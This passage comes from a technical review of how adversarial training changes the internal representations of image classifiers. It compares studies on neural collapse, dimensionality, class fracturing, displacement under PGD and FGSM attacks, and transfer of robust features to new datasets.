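The simplex appears mainly on training images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that standard networks collapse much less on test images than on training images, and they found even weaker collapse on test images after PGD training and TRADES. Attacked test images formed no simplex in either kind of robust network, and both kinds classified fewer than 40% of them correctly. Late in PGD training, accuracy on attacked test images rose while the class means became less regularly arranged.

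Accuracy alone accounts for some of the difference between standard and robust networks. A ten-class network could place every test image exactly on a corner of the simplex but place some on the wrong corner, with these mistakes spread evenly over the classes. At 95% accuracy, the variance within the true classes would be 12% of the variance between them. At 87%, a typical clean accuracy for a robust network, it would be 37%. The less accurate network's collapse score for test images would be three times as high, even though both networks place every image exactly on a corner.

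### How many dimensions the representations use

In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. In the standard network, 12 components accounted for 95% of the variance in the 512 penultimate features, compared with 143 in a robust network with a training budget of 8/255.

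A perfectly collapsed ten-class network needs nine components, because the simplex has nine dimensions with equal variance and any eight of them cover only 89%. The standard network needs 12, so it is close to full collapse, while the robust network needs 143 and is not. Misclassified images can't explain the higher number, because points on ten corners span nine dimensions however many are on the wrong one. The robust network's images must therefore be spread out around the corners.

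The ratio of 143 to 12 exaggerates how much they spread. Suppose a network's nine largest components hold most of the variance, and the rest is distributed evenly over the other 503. The network needs 12 components to reach the 95% cut-off if the remainder is just over 5.0% of the total, and 143 if it is 6.8%. In principle, a shift of less than two percentage points of variance could produce the whole gap. The true difference is probably larger than that, because real networks rarely spread the remainder so evenly, but a count with a fixed cut-off is a crude way to measure it.

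Ramesh and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that robust networks use more of their parameter space, and connect it to adversarial training's need for greater capacity. But the count measures how the images vary, not how many weights the network uses. Most of the extra variation is also in directions that don't affect the readout.

Earlier measurements by Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, show no such gap. They counted the components needed for 99% of the variance on clean test images, also in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18:

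| Dataset | Standard | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 376 | 440 | 339 |

On CIFAR-10 the three networks are almost the same. On CIFAR-100 the PGD-trained network uses the most dimensions and the TRADES network the fewest.

The robust network of Ramesh and colleagues was also trained with TRADES, on practically the same training budget. One TRADES network needed 143 components to reach 95% of the variance, while the other reached 99% with 70. The different cut-offs can't explain this, because a network always needs at least as many components for 99% as for 95%, so the networks or the images must differ in some other way.

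Bashivan and colleagues also provide evidence that robustness doesn't require many dimensions. Their method trains the hidden layers so that a second network can't tell the representations of clean and attacked images apart. On CIFAR-10, the trained network needed only 9 or 12 components (the paper gives both figures) to account for 99% of the variance. The method's two versions scored 34% and 37% under AutoAttack, compared with 36% for PGD training.

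### Fractured classes

Another way to study how classes are arranged is to look at each image's neighbours. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) rank all other images by distance from a given image and record the position, $k^*$, of the first one from a different class. They then divide $k^*$ by the number of images in the given image's class. A high value means that the image is surrounded by others of its own class.

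They then sort classes by the skewness of their $k^*$ values. A class is "fractured" if most values are low with a tail of high ones (skewness above 0.5), "clustered" if most are high (below −0.5), and "overlapped" in between. Using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they compared standard and robust versions of three architectures, the last of which, ViT-B, is a transformer:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Fractured | Overlapped | Clustered |
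|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.2% | 935 | 56 | 9 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 65.3% | 975 | 20 | 5 |
| WideResNet-50, standard | 81.4% | 650 | 135 | 215 |
| WideResNet-50, robust | 69.2% | 895 | 66 | 39 |
| ViT-B, standard | 75.5% | 652 | 149 | 199 |
| ViT-B, robust | 72.9% | 823 | 83 | 94 |

The robust version has more fractured classes in every comparison. But Kotyan and colleagues' rule can label a class fractured even when it is not in separate pieces. Suppose each neighbour of an image has a 10% chance of belonging to another class, independently of the rest. The first neighbour from another class would then be about tenth on average, and the skewness of its position would be about 2. The rule would label this class fractured even though nine in ten neighbours belong to it.

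Lower accuracy also explains part of the increase in fractured classes. Kotyan and colleagues note that $k^*$ tends to be higher in more accurate networks. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, without any attacks, had 60.2% accuracy and 994 fractured classes. The robust ResNet-50, with 65.3% accuracy and 975 fractured classes, falls between that network and the standard one. Accuracy is a less convincing explanation for ViT-B, because the robust version has 171 more fractured classes than the standard one but its accuracy is less than three points lower.

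The number of fractured classes also depends on the layer. The figures for the standard ResNet-50 are identical to those that Kotyan and colleagues give for its class scores, the output of the readout, where 935 classes were fractured. In the penultimate layer of the same network, 837 classes were fractured. This difference between adjacent layers is more than twice the difference between the standard and robust ResNet-50.

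Under attack, $k^*$ largely fails to distinguish the two kinds of network. With PGD at 4/255, 986 classes were fractured in the standard ResNet-50 and 990 in the robust one, although their accuracies were 0% and 36.7%. Cluster leaping may explain this. If many images of a class leap to the same wrong place, they remain neighbours, so $k^*$ does not reflect the move. In a smaller test with 16 broad categories, the average $k^*$ for cars in the standard network rose from 0.18 to 0.36 as the attack budget increased from 2/255 to 8/255, so the stronger attack apparently made the cars more cohesive.

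### Neighbours from other classes

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, argue that classes remain entangled after adversarial training. They trained a network on FGSM images of MNIST digits and reduced its penultimate features to two dimensions with principal component analysis. They then picked ten images and displayed each one's ten nearest neighbours from other classes. Nearly all of an image's displayed neighbours came from a single class. Those of a 5, for example, were mostly 8s.

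This is weak evidence of entanglement. Singh and colleagues searched for neighbours only among other classes, so they would have found some however well separated the classes were. A perfectly collapsed network could produce the same picture, because all the images of the nearest other class would be at a single point. Reducing the features to two dimensions also pushes classes together, since any two dimensions of a ten-class simplex contain only 22% of its variance. The study did not include a standard network for comparison, and it used FGSM, which is a weak form of adversarial training.

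Their CIFAR-100 measurements are more relevant. They attacked images from ten randomly chosen classes with PGD and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each image's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored −0.008, so the attacked images were on average no closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. Adding Singh and colleagues' correction, one of several training methods that impose class separation, raised the score only to 0.009. Substantial overlap is expected because PGD-trained networks of this kind correctly classify fewer than a third of attacked CIFAR-100 test images.

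### What remains of the conflict

The findings on neighbours are mostly consistent with those of Su and colleagues. Kotyan and colleagues used validation images, and Su and colleagues, using a different dataset and architecture, also found classes less compact on unseen images after adversarial training. The MNIST result has no standard network for comparison, so it can't show the effect of adversarial training.

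The 143 components are harder to interpret, but they need not conflict with the simplex in PGD-trained networks, because the training method differs. Su and colleagues found that TRADES networks resist collapse even after 400 passes. The length of training probably adds to the gap between the standard and TRADES networks. Ramesh and colleagues list 100 passes for TRADES and 300 for standard training, which also used two and a half times as much weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Both differences would tend to make the standard network more collapsed. Ramesh and colleagues do not state whether they analysed training or test images.

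TRADES can't be the whole explanation, because Bashivan and colleagues' TRADES network used no more dimensions than their standard one. They listed a training schedule of 300 passes for CIFAR-10, measured test images, and normalised the features before the readout. Any of these might account for the lower count, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

It is also unclear whether a PGD-trained network that has collapsed by Su and colleagues' measure uses few dimensions. NC1 covers only the nine directions in which the class means differ, while principal component analysis covers all 512. Images of the same class could lie close together along those nine directions but vary widely along the rest, in which case the network would have both a clean simplex and a high component count.

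Researchers could settle most of this with one experiment. They would train standard, PGD and TRADES versions of ResNet-18 with the same starting weights, weight decay and number of epochs, saving each network after 100, 300 and 400 epochs. They would then measure the penultimate layer on the same training and test images, both clean and attacked, and report the within-class variance separately for the nine class directions and the remaining 503. Repeating the test-set measurements on only the images that all three networks classify correctly would reduce the influence of differences in accuracy.

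If, after 400 passes, the PGD network needed about a dozen components on clean training images and the TRADES network still needed far more, the gap that Ramesh and colleagues found would come mainly from TRADES. If both needed far more than the standard network, adversarial training itself would be adding variation within classes that the collapse score doesn't measure. If the three networks' component counts converged between 100 and 400 passes, the gap would come mostly from stopping one network early.

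## How far representations move as perturbations grow

A network's representations may stay clustered by class under a weak attack and scatter under a stronger one, so researchers measure how far they move at several perturbation budgets. The results are easy to misread because an experimenter can change the budget used in the attack, in training, or in both.

### Attack budget and training budget

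Raising the attack budget on a fixed network shows how fast its representations move. Each change in the training budget produces a different network, and comparing those networks under the same attack shows the effect of stronger training. Su and colleagues made this second comparison by training networks at a range of budgets and attacking them all at 8/255.

Many studies instead attack each network at the budget used to train it. Suppose the normalised displacement is 0.10 in a network trained and attacked at 4/255, and 0.12 in one trained and attacked at 8/255. The attack budget has doubled, but the displacement has risen by only a fifth. Stronger training may have made representations steadier, or representations in both networks may stop moving much once an attack exceeds 4/255. Attacking both networks at both budgets would distinguish these explanations and take only two extra measurements.

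### A displacement curve for CIFAR-10

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, trained a standard and a robust version of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They trained the robust version on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They then kept both networks fixed and attacked validation images with PGD at eight budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255.

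To measure movement, they took each channel of a layer (the units that apply one filter across the image) and divided the total change in its activations by their total size on the clean image:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\|F(x_i)-F(x'_i)\|_1}{\|F(x_i)\|_1}$$

Here $F(x_i)$ and $F(x'_i)$ are the channel's activations for image *i* before and after the attack, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. A ratio of 1 means that the activations changed, in total, by as much as their own size. Like normalised displacement, the ratio stays the same if all the features are rescaled, but it doesn't relate the movement to the distances between images. These are the results for the last convolutional layer, with the accuracies that the paper gives:

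| Attack budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change, standard | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Relative change, robust | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, standard | – | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy, robust | – | 72.2% | 57.5% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

In the standard network, an attack of 1/255 causes 57% of the change in representations seen at 8/255, and the step from 7/255 to 8/255 adds only 0.02. In the robust network, the change is almost proportional to the attack budget up to 4/255 and then grows more slowly. The standard network's representations move about ten times as much as the robust network's at 1/255, but less than three times as much at 8/255. Any figure for how much adversarial training reduces movement should therefore include the attack budget.

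Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the standard network's curve flattens because its intermediate layers remove noise. That is hard to reconcile with the network classifying only 2.5% of images correctly at 4/255, where the curve flattens. Cluster leaping is a likelier explanation. Once PGD has moved an image into another class's cluster, there may be little room to move it further.

The robust network also starts misclassifying images after much smaller movements in their representations. At 8/255 its accuracy has dropped from 85.1% to 37.2%, yet its representations have changed less than the standard network's do at 1/255. This may be because the robust network's clean images lie closer to the class boundaries, relative to the size of their activations. If so, adversarial training would protect labels mainly by reducing *L*, the sensitivity of the layers below, rather than by enlarging the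 safe radius. The ratio can't confirm this, because it includes movement in directions that don't affect the readout.

The change also builds up from layer to layer. At 8/255, the ratio in the standard network's last four convolutional layers rises from 1.18 to 1.42, 1.54 and 1.88. In the robust network it rises from 0.42 to 0.62 and 0.89, then drops to 0.66. The ratios just after the ReLU units are far higher, reaching about 20 in the standard network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that ReLUs amplify the error, but a ReLU can't move two values further apart, because it leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The ratio probably jumps because setting values to zero shrinks the clean activations in the denominator.

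The paper doesn't make clear whether these averages cover every channel or only the most sensitive tenth, as a related chart does. If they cover only the most sensitive tenth, typical channels change less than the table suggests.

### Clouds of images on ImageNet

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather et al., 2021) measured the spread of whole groups of representations instead of the distance between pairs. It compared a standard ResNet-50, one adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and two networks with a noisy front end. The front end replaces the first layers with fixed edge detectors modelled on monkey primary visual cortex, then adds random noise, so the same image gives a slightly different representation each time.

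They call a cloud of representations a manifold. A class manifold contains the representations of different images from one class, and an exemplar manifold contains those of many altered versions of a single image. Manifold width combines two properties of the cloud:

$$\text{width} = R_M\sqrt{D_M}$$

The radius $R_M$ and dimension $D_M$ describe the parts of the cloud that determine where a flat boundary between clouds can go. A cloud of radius 1 in four dimensions and a cloud of radius 0.5 in 16 dimensions both have a width of 2.

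Width matters because wide clouds are harder to separate. In the theory behind the measure, capacity is the largest number of clouds per feature that a flat boundary can usually split into two randomly chosen groups. Single points have a capacity of 2. For clouds with randomly placed centres, a width *w* makes the problem about as hard as separating single points while keeping every point at least *w* from the boundary. By the formula for that problem, a width of 1 cuts the capacity from 2 to about 0.52. With 5,000 features, the limit would fall from 10,000 points to about 2,600 clouds.

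To study the class manifolds, Dapello and colleagues attacked 50 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes with 64-step PGD. In the penultimate layer, the manifolds widened fastest in the standard network, more slowly in the noisy networks and slowest in the robust one. Capacity fell along with accuracy across the networks and attack strengths, so it reflects changes that matter for classification.

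This experiment used two very small attack budgets, the larger being 1/255, a quarter of the robust network's training budget, and the smaller a quarter of that. The results therefore don't show what happens to the robust network's classes near or beyond its training budget. Dapello and colleagues also didn't average the gradient over several noise samples when attacking the noisy networks here, although they did when measuring accuracy. A somewhat weaker attack may account for part of those networks' advantage over the standard one.

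The exemplar manifolds consisted of 50 altered versions of each of 100 images, made using FGSM from random starting points with budgets up to 8/255. At 8/255, twice the robust network's training budget, the cloud around each image kept roughly the same width across that network's layers. The cloud widened in the standard and noisy networks. Two further robust networks, one trained with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and the other with a budget of 3 in the ℓ2 norm, followed the same pattern as the first in a related analysis of capacity.

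The noisy networks are more robust than the standard network even though their exemplar clouds also grow. Their noise already spreads a single clean image into a wide cloud. Just after the noise was added, one noisy network had a clean exemplar capacity of 0.13, while a network without noise has the maximum of 2. Under weak attacks, the attacked cloud has about the same capacity as this clean cloud, and a linear classifier has trouble telling the two apart. The clouds separate as the attack grows. Later layers have learned to label the whole noisy cloud correctly, so a small attack that stays within it does little harm.

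A wide cloud can thus be compatible with some robustness. A narrow cloud may still lie far from the clean image, because width measures only the spread around the cloud's own centre. If an attack moved all 50 versions of an image by the same amount in the same direction, the width wouldn't change, however far they moved.

### One-step attacks, many-step attacks and random changes

Dapello and colleagues used FGSM for the exemplar clouds because they needed 50 different perturbations, and PGD often found the same one several times, especially in robust networks. FGSM is a sensible way to sample the surroundings of an image, but it probably understates how far an attacker could move the representation.

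Other measurements support this. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) reports much larger relative changes in layer activations under PGD than under FGSM in all its experiments. The difference may be greatest in late layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a layer's activations with a few features from a large set. In the last group of layers in ResNet-18, PGD multiplied the number of active features by 2.8, and FGSM by only 1.02. In earlier layers, the two attacks had similar effects.

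One-step attacks are particularly misleading tests of networks trained on them. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) found that PGD distorted the features of FGSM-trained networks less than those of standard networks, but the FGSM-trained networks still misclassified most images under PGD. Their accuracy on two datasets was 94.9% and 85.3% under FGSM, but only 6.1% and 10.4% under PGD.

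Even PGD results depend on the number of steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a representation) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. With ten steps, ViT-B/16, a transformer, kept 60.1% of its correct labels. With 200 steps it kept 8.4%, while another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only two percentage points. They measured margins rather than displacement in hidden layers, but a displacement curve based on a short attack could presumably rank networks incorrectly for the same reason.

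Dapello and colleagues repeated many of their exemplar experiments with random perturbations, which are weaker than adversarial ones of the same maximum size, and got similar results. This suggests that a robust network keeps representations compact across the whole neighbourhood of an image, not just in the directions an attacker would choose. By contrast, *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) found that random perturbations shrank in the third stage of a residual network, while adversarial (FGSM) perturbations grew sharply towards the end of that stage.

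The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. The 2019 study tracked the size of individual perturbations, including any movement that attacked versions of an image share. Manifold width excludes this shared movement, which may be what makes an attack more damaging than noise.

### Training that directly penalises movement

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't directly penalise movement in the hidden layers, but some newer methods do. FARE is one such method for CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest description. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, give its loss for an image *x* as

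$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ is the one in training. The loss is small only if every permitted version of the image lands close to where the original encoder put the clean image.

This limits displacement. The unaltered image is also within the budget, so $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x+\delta)$ are both within $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(x)}$ of the same point and at most twice that distance from each other. In practice PGD only estimates the maximum, so an attack that PGD misses could move the representation further. Small displacement in a FARE encoder is therefore mainly a sign that the training worked, and weaker evidence about what robustness requires.

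Keeping representations still in this way can reduce accuracy on clean images. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE did so considerably at training budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. Their own method, LORE, also limits how far each clean image's representation may drift from the original. When they loosened that limit, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026) attacked images with 100-step PGD at 4/255, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the clean and attacked images and measured how far each representation moved. In standard CLIP encoders, weak noise moved the representations of attacked images slightly less than those of clean images, but stronger noise moved them more. In the robust encoders FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, noise moved both by nearly the same amount at every level tested, on all eight datasets.

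This fits the idea that attacked images in a robust encoder stay in the same sort of region as clean ones. But it doesn't measure how far the attack moved them, because two distant points can respond to noise in the same way.

### Small networks on MNIST

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne applied their displacement and neighbour-recovery measures, described above, to 48 small networks. Each network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three are standard. The other 45 were adversarially trained using three one-step attacks, which they call FGSM, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, at five budgets, with three random starts for each combination of attack and budget. The budgets run from 2/255 ("Extreme Low") to 32/255 ("Extreme High") for FGSM and ℓ∞, and from 0.125 to 2 for ℓ2.

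Each robust network was tested under all three attacks, but only at the budget used to train it. In all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget, the robust networks' representations moved no further, on average, than the standard networks' did under the same attack. This is consistent evidence that adversarial training reduces movement, at least for tiny networks and one-step attacks.

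Only the standard networks are the same at every attack budget. In their 64-unit layer, MMD² between clean and FGSM-attacked images rose from 0.00017 at 2/255 to 0.0341 at 32/255. Its square root, which is roughly proportional to displacement for small movements, nearly doubled with each doubling of the budget and rose 14-fold overall. It showed no sign of the early flattening that Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw under PGD on CIFAR-10. The difference could come from the attack, the data or the depth of the network.

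For the FGSM-trained networks, the same quantity rose only ninefold. The slower growth may be due partly to stronger training at the higher budgets and partly to how each of these networks responds to larger attacks. The experiment can't separate the two because the training and attack budgets changed together.

### Attacks with the same ε but different sizes

Ismalej and colleagues' most striking claim is that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways. Judged by its own attack, the ℓ∞-trained network loses the least accuracy. Judged by displacement, it is the least stable of the three robust networks. To see where this reversal comes from, it helps to look at the attacks. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Before clipping pixels to the valid range, the three perturbations are

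$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\infty} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}.$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, which Huang and colleagues show is the strongest single step under an ℓ∞ budget. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues label ℓ∞ moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by proportionally less. With a gradient of (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves all four pixels by 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.6, while the other attack moves one pixel by 0.1 and the rest by 0.033, raising the loss by about 0.4.

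The difference is much larger in a real image, which has hundreds of pixels and very uneven gradients. At the High budget, where ε is 16/255 for both attacks, FGSM changed the images by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.33, compared with 0.32 for the attack labelled ℓ∞. The average pixel moved by more than half of ε under FGSM and by about a tenth of ε under the other attack.

The formulas also show that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks point in the same direction and differ only in length. An ℓ∞-trained network should therefore resemble an ℓ2-trained network with a smaller budget. The published accuracies bear this out when the attacks are lined up by the size of the change they made:

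| Attack used for training and testing | Average ℓ2 change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the attack | Standard network under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.32 | 90.9% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.38 | 90.8% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 0.64 | 91.4% | 74.1% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 0.76 | 91.6% | 69.6% | 43.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network at the High budget looks very similar to the ℓ2-trained network at Medium. The ℓ∞ network was trained on much smaller perturbations than the other High networks, so describing them all as trained at one budget is misleading.

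*Adversarial Robustness and the Evolution of Latent Geometries in Neural Networks* (Ismalej, 2025), an earlier presentation of the project, supports this reading. It used the same attack formulas and, at the Extreme High budget, reported training accuracies of 99.6% for the ℓ∞-trained network, 67.8% for the ℓ2-trained one and 65.2% for the FGSM-trained one. The latter two networks did far better on clean test images, so these must be accuracies on attacked images, which means the ℓ∞-trained network had almost nothing left to learn from its attack.

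Matching attacks by ℓ2 size works well for these two because they share a direction, but it doesn't make FGSM equivalent to them. Spreading a change evenly over the pixels, as FGSM does, uses ℓ2 distance inefficiently. An FGSM attack with an average size of 0.67 left the standard network with 66.1% accuracy, whereas the slightly smaller ℓ∞ attack in the table left it with 51.4%. So FGSM is stronger than the other attacks at the same ε but weaker at the same ℓ2 distance. The simplest fair test is to attack every network in the same way at the same budget.

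### Whether accuracy and geometry disagree

Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the attacks are unequal. They point out that at 8/255 the standard network loses 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack, and they suggest matching attacks by applied size in future work. They conclude that geometric measures allow a fairer comparison, because every network can face every attack. But accuracy can be measured under every attack too, and their tables include those figures. At the High budget the results in the 64-unit layer are:

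| Network trained on | Accuracy lost, own attack | MMD² × 1,000, own attack | Accuracy lost, FGSM | MMD² × 1,000, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 3.2 | 18.6 points | 3.2 |
| ℓ2 | 22.0 points | 2.4 | 23.1 points | 4.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 8.9 points | 0.4 | 37.8 points | 5.7 |
| Clean images only | – | – | 59.7 points | 9.6 |

Under the attack it was trained on, the ℓ∞-trained network does best on both accuracy and geometry. Its normalised displacement is 0.072, about half the FGSM-trained network's 0.145. Under FGSM, it is the worst of the robust networks on both measures, and all four kinds of network rank in the same order on accuracy as on geometry.

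The reversal appears because the paper compares accuracy under each network's own attack with displacement averaged over all three attacks. When both are averaged over the three attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network has the largest displacement and the lowest accuracy of the robust networks at the Medium, High and Extreme High budgets. Its displacements are 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233, and its accuracies are 79.1%, 64.7% and 39.4%. At the High budget, the FGSM- and ℓ2-trained networks both average about 75% accuracy.

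Measuring how much of the standard network's accuracy loss each defence prevents is another way to account for the difficulty of each attack. At the High budget, with each defence tested against its own attack, FGSM training prevents 69% of the loss, ℓ2 training 53% and ℓ∞ training 30%. The ℓ∞-trained network had looked the most robust, but it ranks last here, as it does on displacement.

Accuracy and displacement rank the networks in the same order here, but they still aren't interchangeable, and their percentage reductions need not match. Under FGSM at the Extreme High budget, the ℓ∞-trained network's average displacement on the three-dimensional map is 28% lower than the standard network's, and its accuracy loss is 16% smaller. The FGSM-trained network's displacement is 50% lower than the standard network's, and its accuracy loss is 62% smaller. It might not keep its lead under PGD, because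 networks trained on large one-step attacks often fail against multi-step attacks.

One disagreement about ranking does remain. When all the networks face the ℓ2 attack, the ℓ∞-trained network has the lowest MMD² in the 64-unit layer but the lowest accuracy of the three defences. At the High budget the differences in MMD² are no larger than the variation between random starts. They are clearer at Extreme High:

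| Network trained on | Accuracy, ℓ2 attack | MMD² × 1,000, layer | MMD² × 1,000, map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| ℓ2 | 49.9% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 24.8% | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Clean images only | 9.2% | 15.2 | 20.6 |

MMD compares clean and attacked images as groups, not pair by pair, so it can be low even if the attack moves many images into other classes' clusters. That could explain the low figure for the ℓ∞-trained network, which mislabels three-quarters of these images. But with only three random starts per network, the gap between 6.5 and 7.2 may be due to chance.

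### The layer and the map

The last column of the table complicates that explanation. On the three-dimensional M-PHATE map, the ℓ∞-trained network has by far the highest MMD² of the three defences, so the measure no longer disagrees with accuracy. Whether geometry and accuracy conflict can therefore depend on the space in which MMD² is measured.

The same choice affects neighbour recovery. For the standard network under FGSM at 16/255, recovery was 0.874 in the layer but only 0.247 on the map. The map figure seems to fit the network's 29.6% accuracy under that attack better, but this is partly a coincidence, since the map loses many neighbours even when the attack is weak.

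At this layer, 87.4% of attacked images still have their original among the ten nearest of the 1,000 clean images, yet the network misclassifies 70.4% of attacked images. At least 57.8% must therefore fall into both groups, so at least four in five misclassified images still have their original among their ten nearest clean images.

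## Whether robust representations are more useful

A representation can change little under adversarial attack and still describe the image poorly. Researchers have tested its quality more directly by reconstructing images from it, reusing it for new tasks and comparing it with what people see.

### Reconstructing an image from its representation

To find out which images a network treats as equal, Engstrom and colleagues took a target image $x_2$ and an unrelated starting image $x_1$. They then searched for a change δ that would give the starting image the target's representation:

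$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $R(x)$ is the penultimate representation. Jones and colleagues later used the same inversion procedure to compare networks. Its objective has no term that rewards natural-looking results.

Engstrom and colleagues adjusted a starting image to make its representation match that of a target image. They did this with standard and robust ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. In the standard networks, the adjusted image's representation came very close to the target's, but the image still looked like the starting one. In the robust networks, the adjusted image came to resemble the target, whatever the starting image was.

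A standard network can treat a barely altered image of a dog and an ordinary image of a ship as the same input, because the readout receives only the representation. In a robust network, when inversion produces an image with the same representation as another, the two also look broadly alike to a person.

Lower sensitivity explains part of this. If a representation moves at most *L* times as far as the image, closing a gap of *D* between two representations requires changing the image by at least *D*/*L*. Engstrom and colleagues capped the ℓ2 size of the change and found that they could nearly match the target's representation in the standard network under a small cap, but in the robust network they needed a cap far above the largest perturbation used in its training.

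Low sensitivity explains why the change must be large, but not why it looks like the target. Some of the target's features appeared even when the change was tightly capped. Inverting robust networks also worked for artificial patterns and for photographs from classes outside the training data, so the networks' representations keep visual detail that the original task doesn't need.

The classifier may not use the image detail that can be recovered from its representation. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) count only the information about an image that survives when they add noise to the network's weights, to mimic the randomness of training. By this measure, adversarial training reduces the information in the representation, even though the image can be reconstructed well from the network without noise. They also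 point out that a robust feature isn't always a good one. In CIFAR-10, for example, green is strongly associated with frogs because the pictures aren't varied enough.

### Transfer to new tasks

Detail that is irrelevant to one task may help with another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, ranging from aircraft to textures, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained four residual architectures on ImageNet, each in a standard version and in robust versions with ℓ2 training budgets from 0.01 to 5. A budget of 3, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each colour value by about two levels. They tested both fixed-feature transfer, which trains only a new readout, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

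With fixed features, the best robust network beat the best standard one on every dataset. The margin ranged from 0.06 percentage points on textures to 21 points on CIFAR-100, where the robust network reached 81.2% accuracy and the standard one 60.1%. With full fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 margin fell to three points, and the robust networks were ahead on nine datasets, level on one and behind on two by less than 0.2 points. A standard network can evidently make up most of the difference when all its weights are trained.

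These comparisons use the best budget for each dataset, which hides how much the budget matters. The fixed-feature results for ResNet-50 show it more clearly:

| ℓ2 training budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the original task | 75.8% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
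| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 57.7% |

The CIFAR results peak at a budget of 3, where the network has lost 13 points on ImageNet. On seven of the 12 datasets, ResNet-50 did best with a budget of 0.1 or less, and on one of those seven (flowers), standard training was best. A large budget still reduces accuracy with full fine-tuning. On pets, ResNet-50 reached 93.5% when it started from standard weights, but only 88.1% when it started from weights trained at a budget of 5.

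Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with robustness. The best robust result on every dataset came from the widest of the four architectures, whose standard version transferred unusually poorly. Training this architecture against attacks with a budget of only 0.01 raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% but barely changed its ImageNet accuracy. That budget allows an average change per pixel value of less than a hundredth of one 8-bit level, and in the other three architectures it changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by no more than about 2.5 points. The large CIFAR-10 gain therefore seems more likely to come from a peculiarity of that one standard network than from training against attacks.

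Without the widest architecture, the advantage of robust networks falls below one point or disappears on seven of the 12 datasets. It remains at roughly two to three points on Caltech-101, cars and aircraft, and at about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Salman and colleagues also report that extra width helps transfer in robust networks but not in standard ones, but this finding also depends heavily on that unusual architecture.

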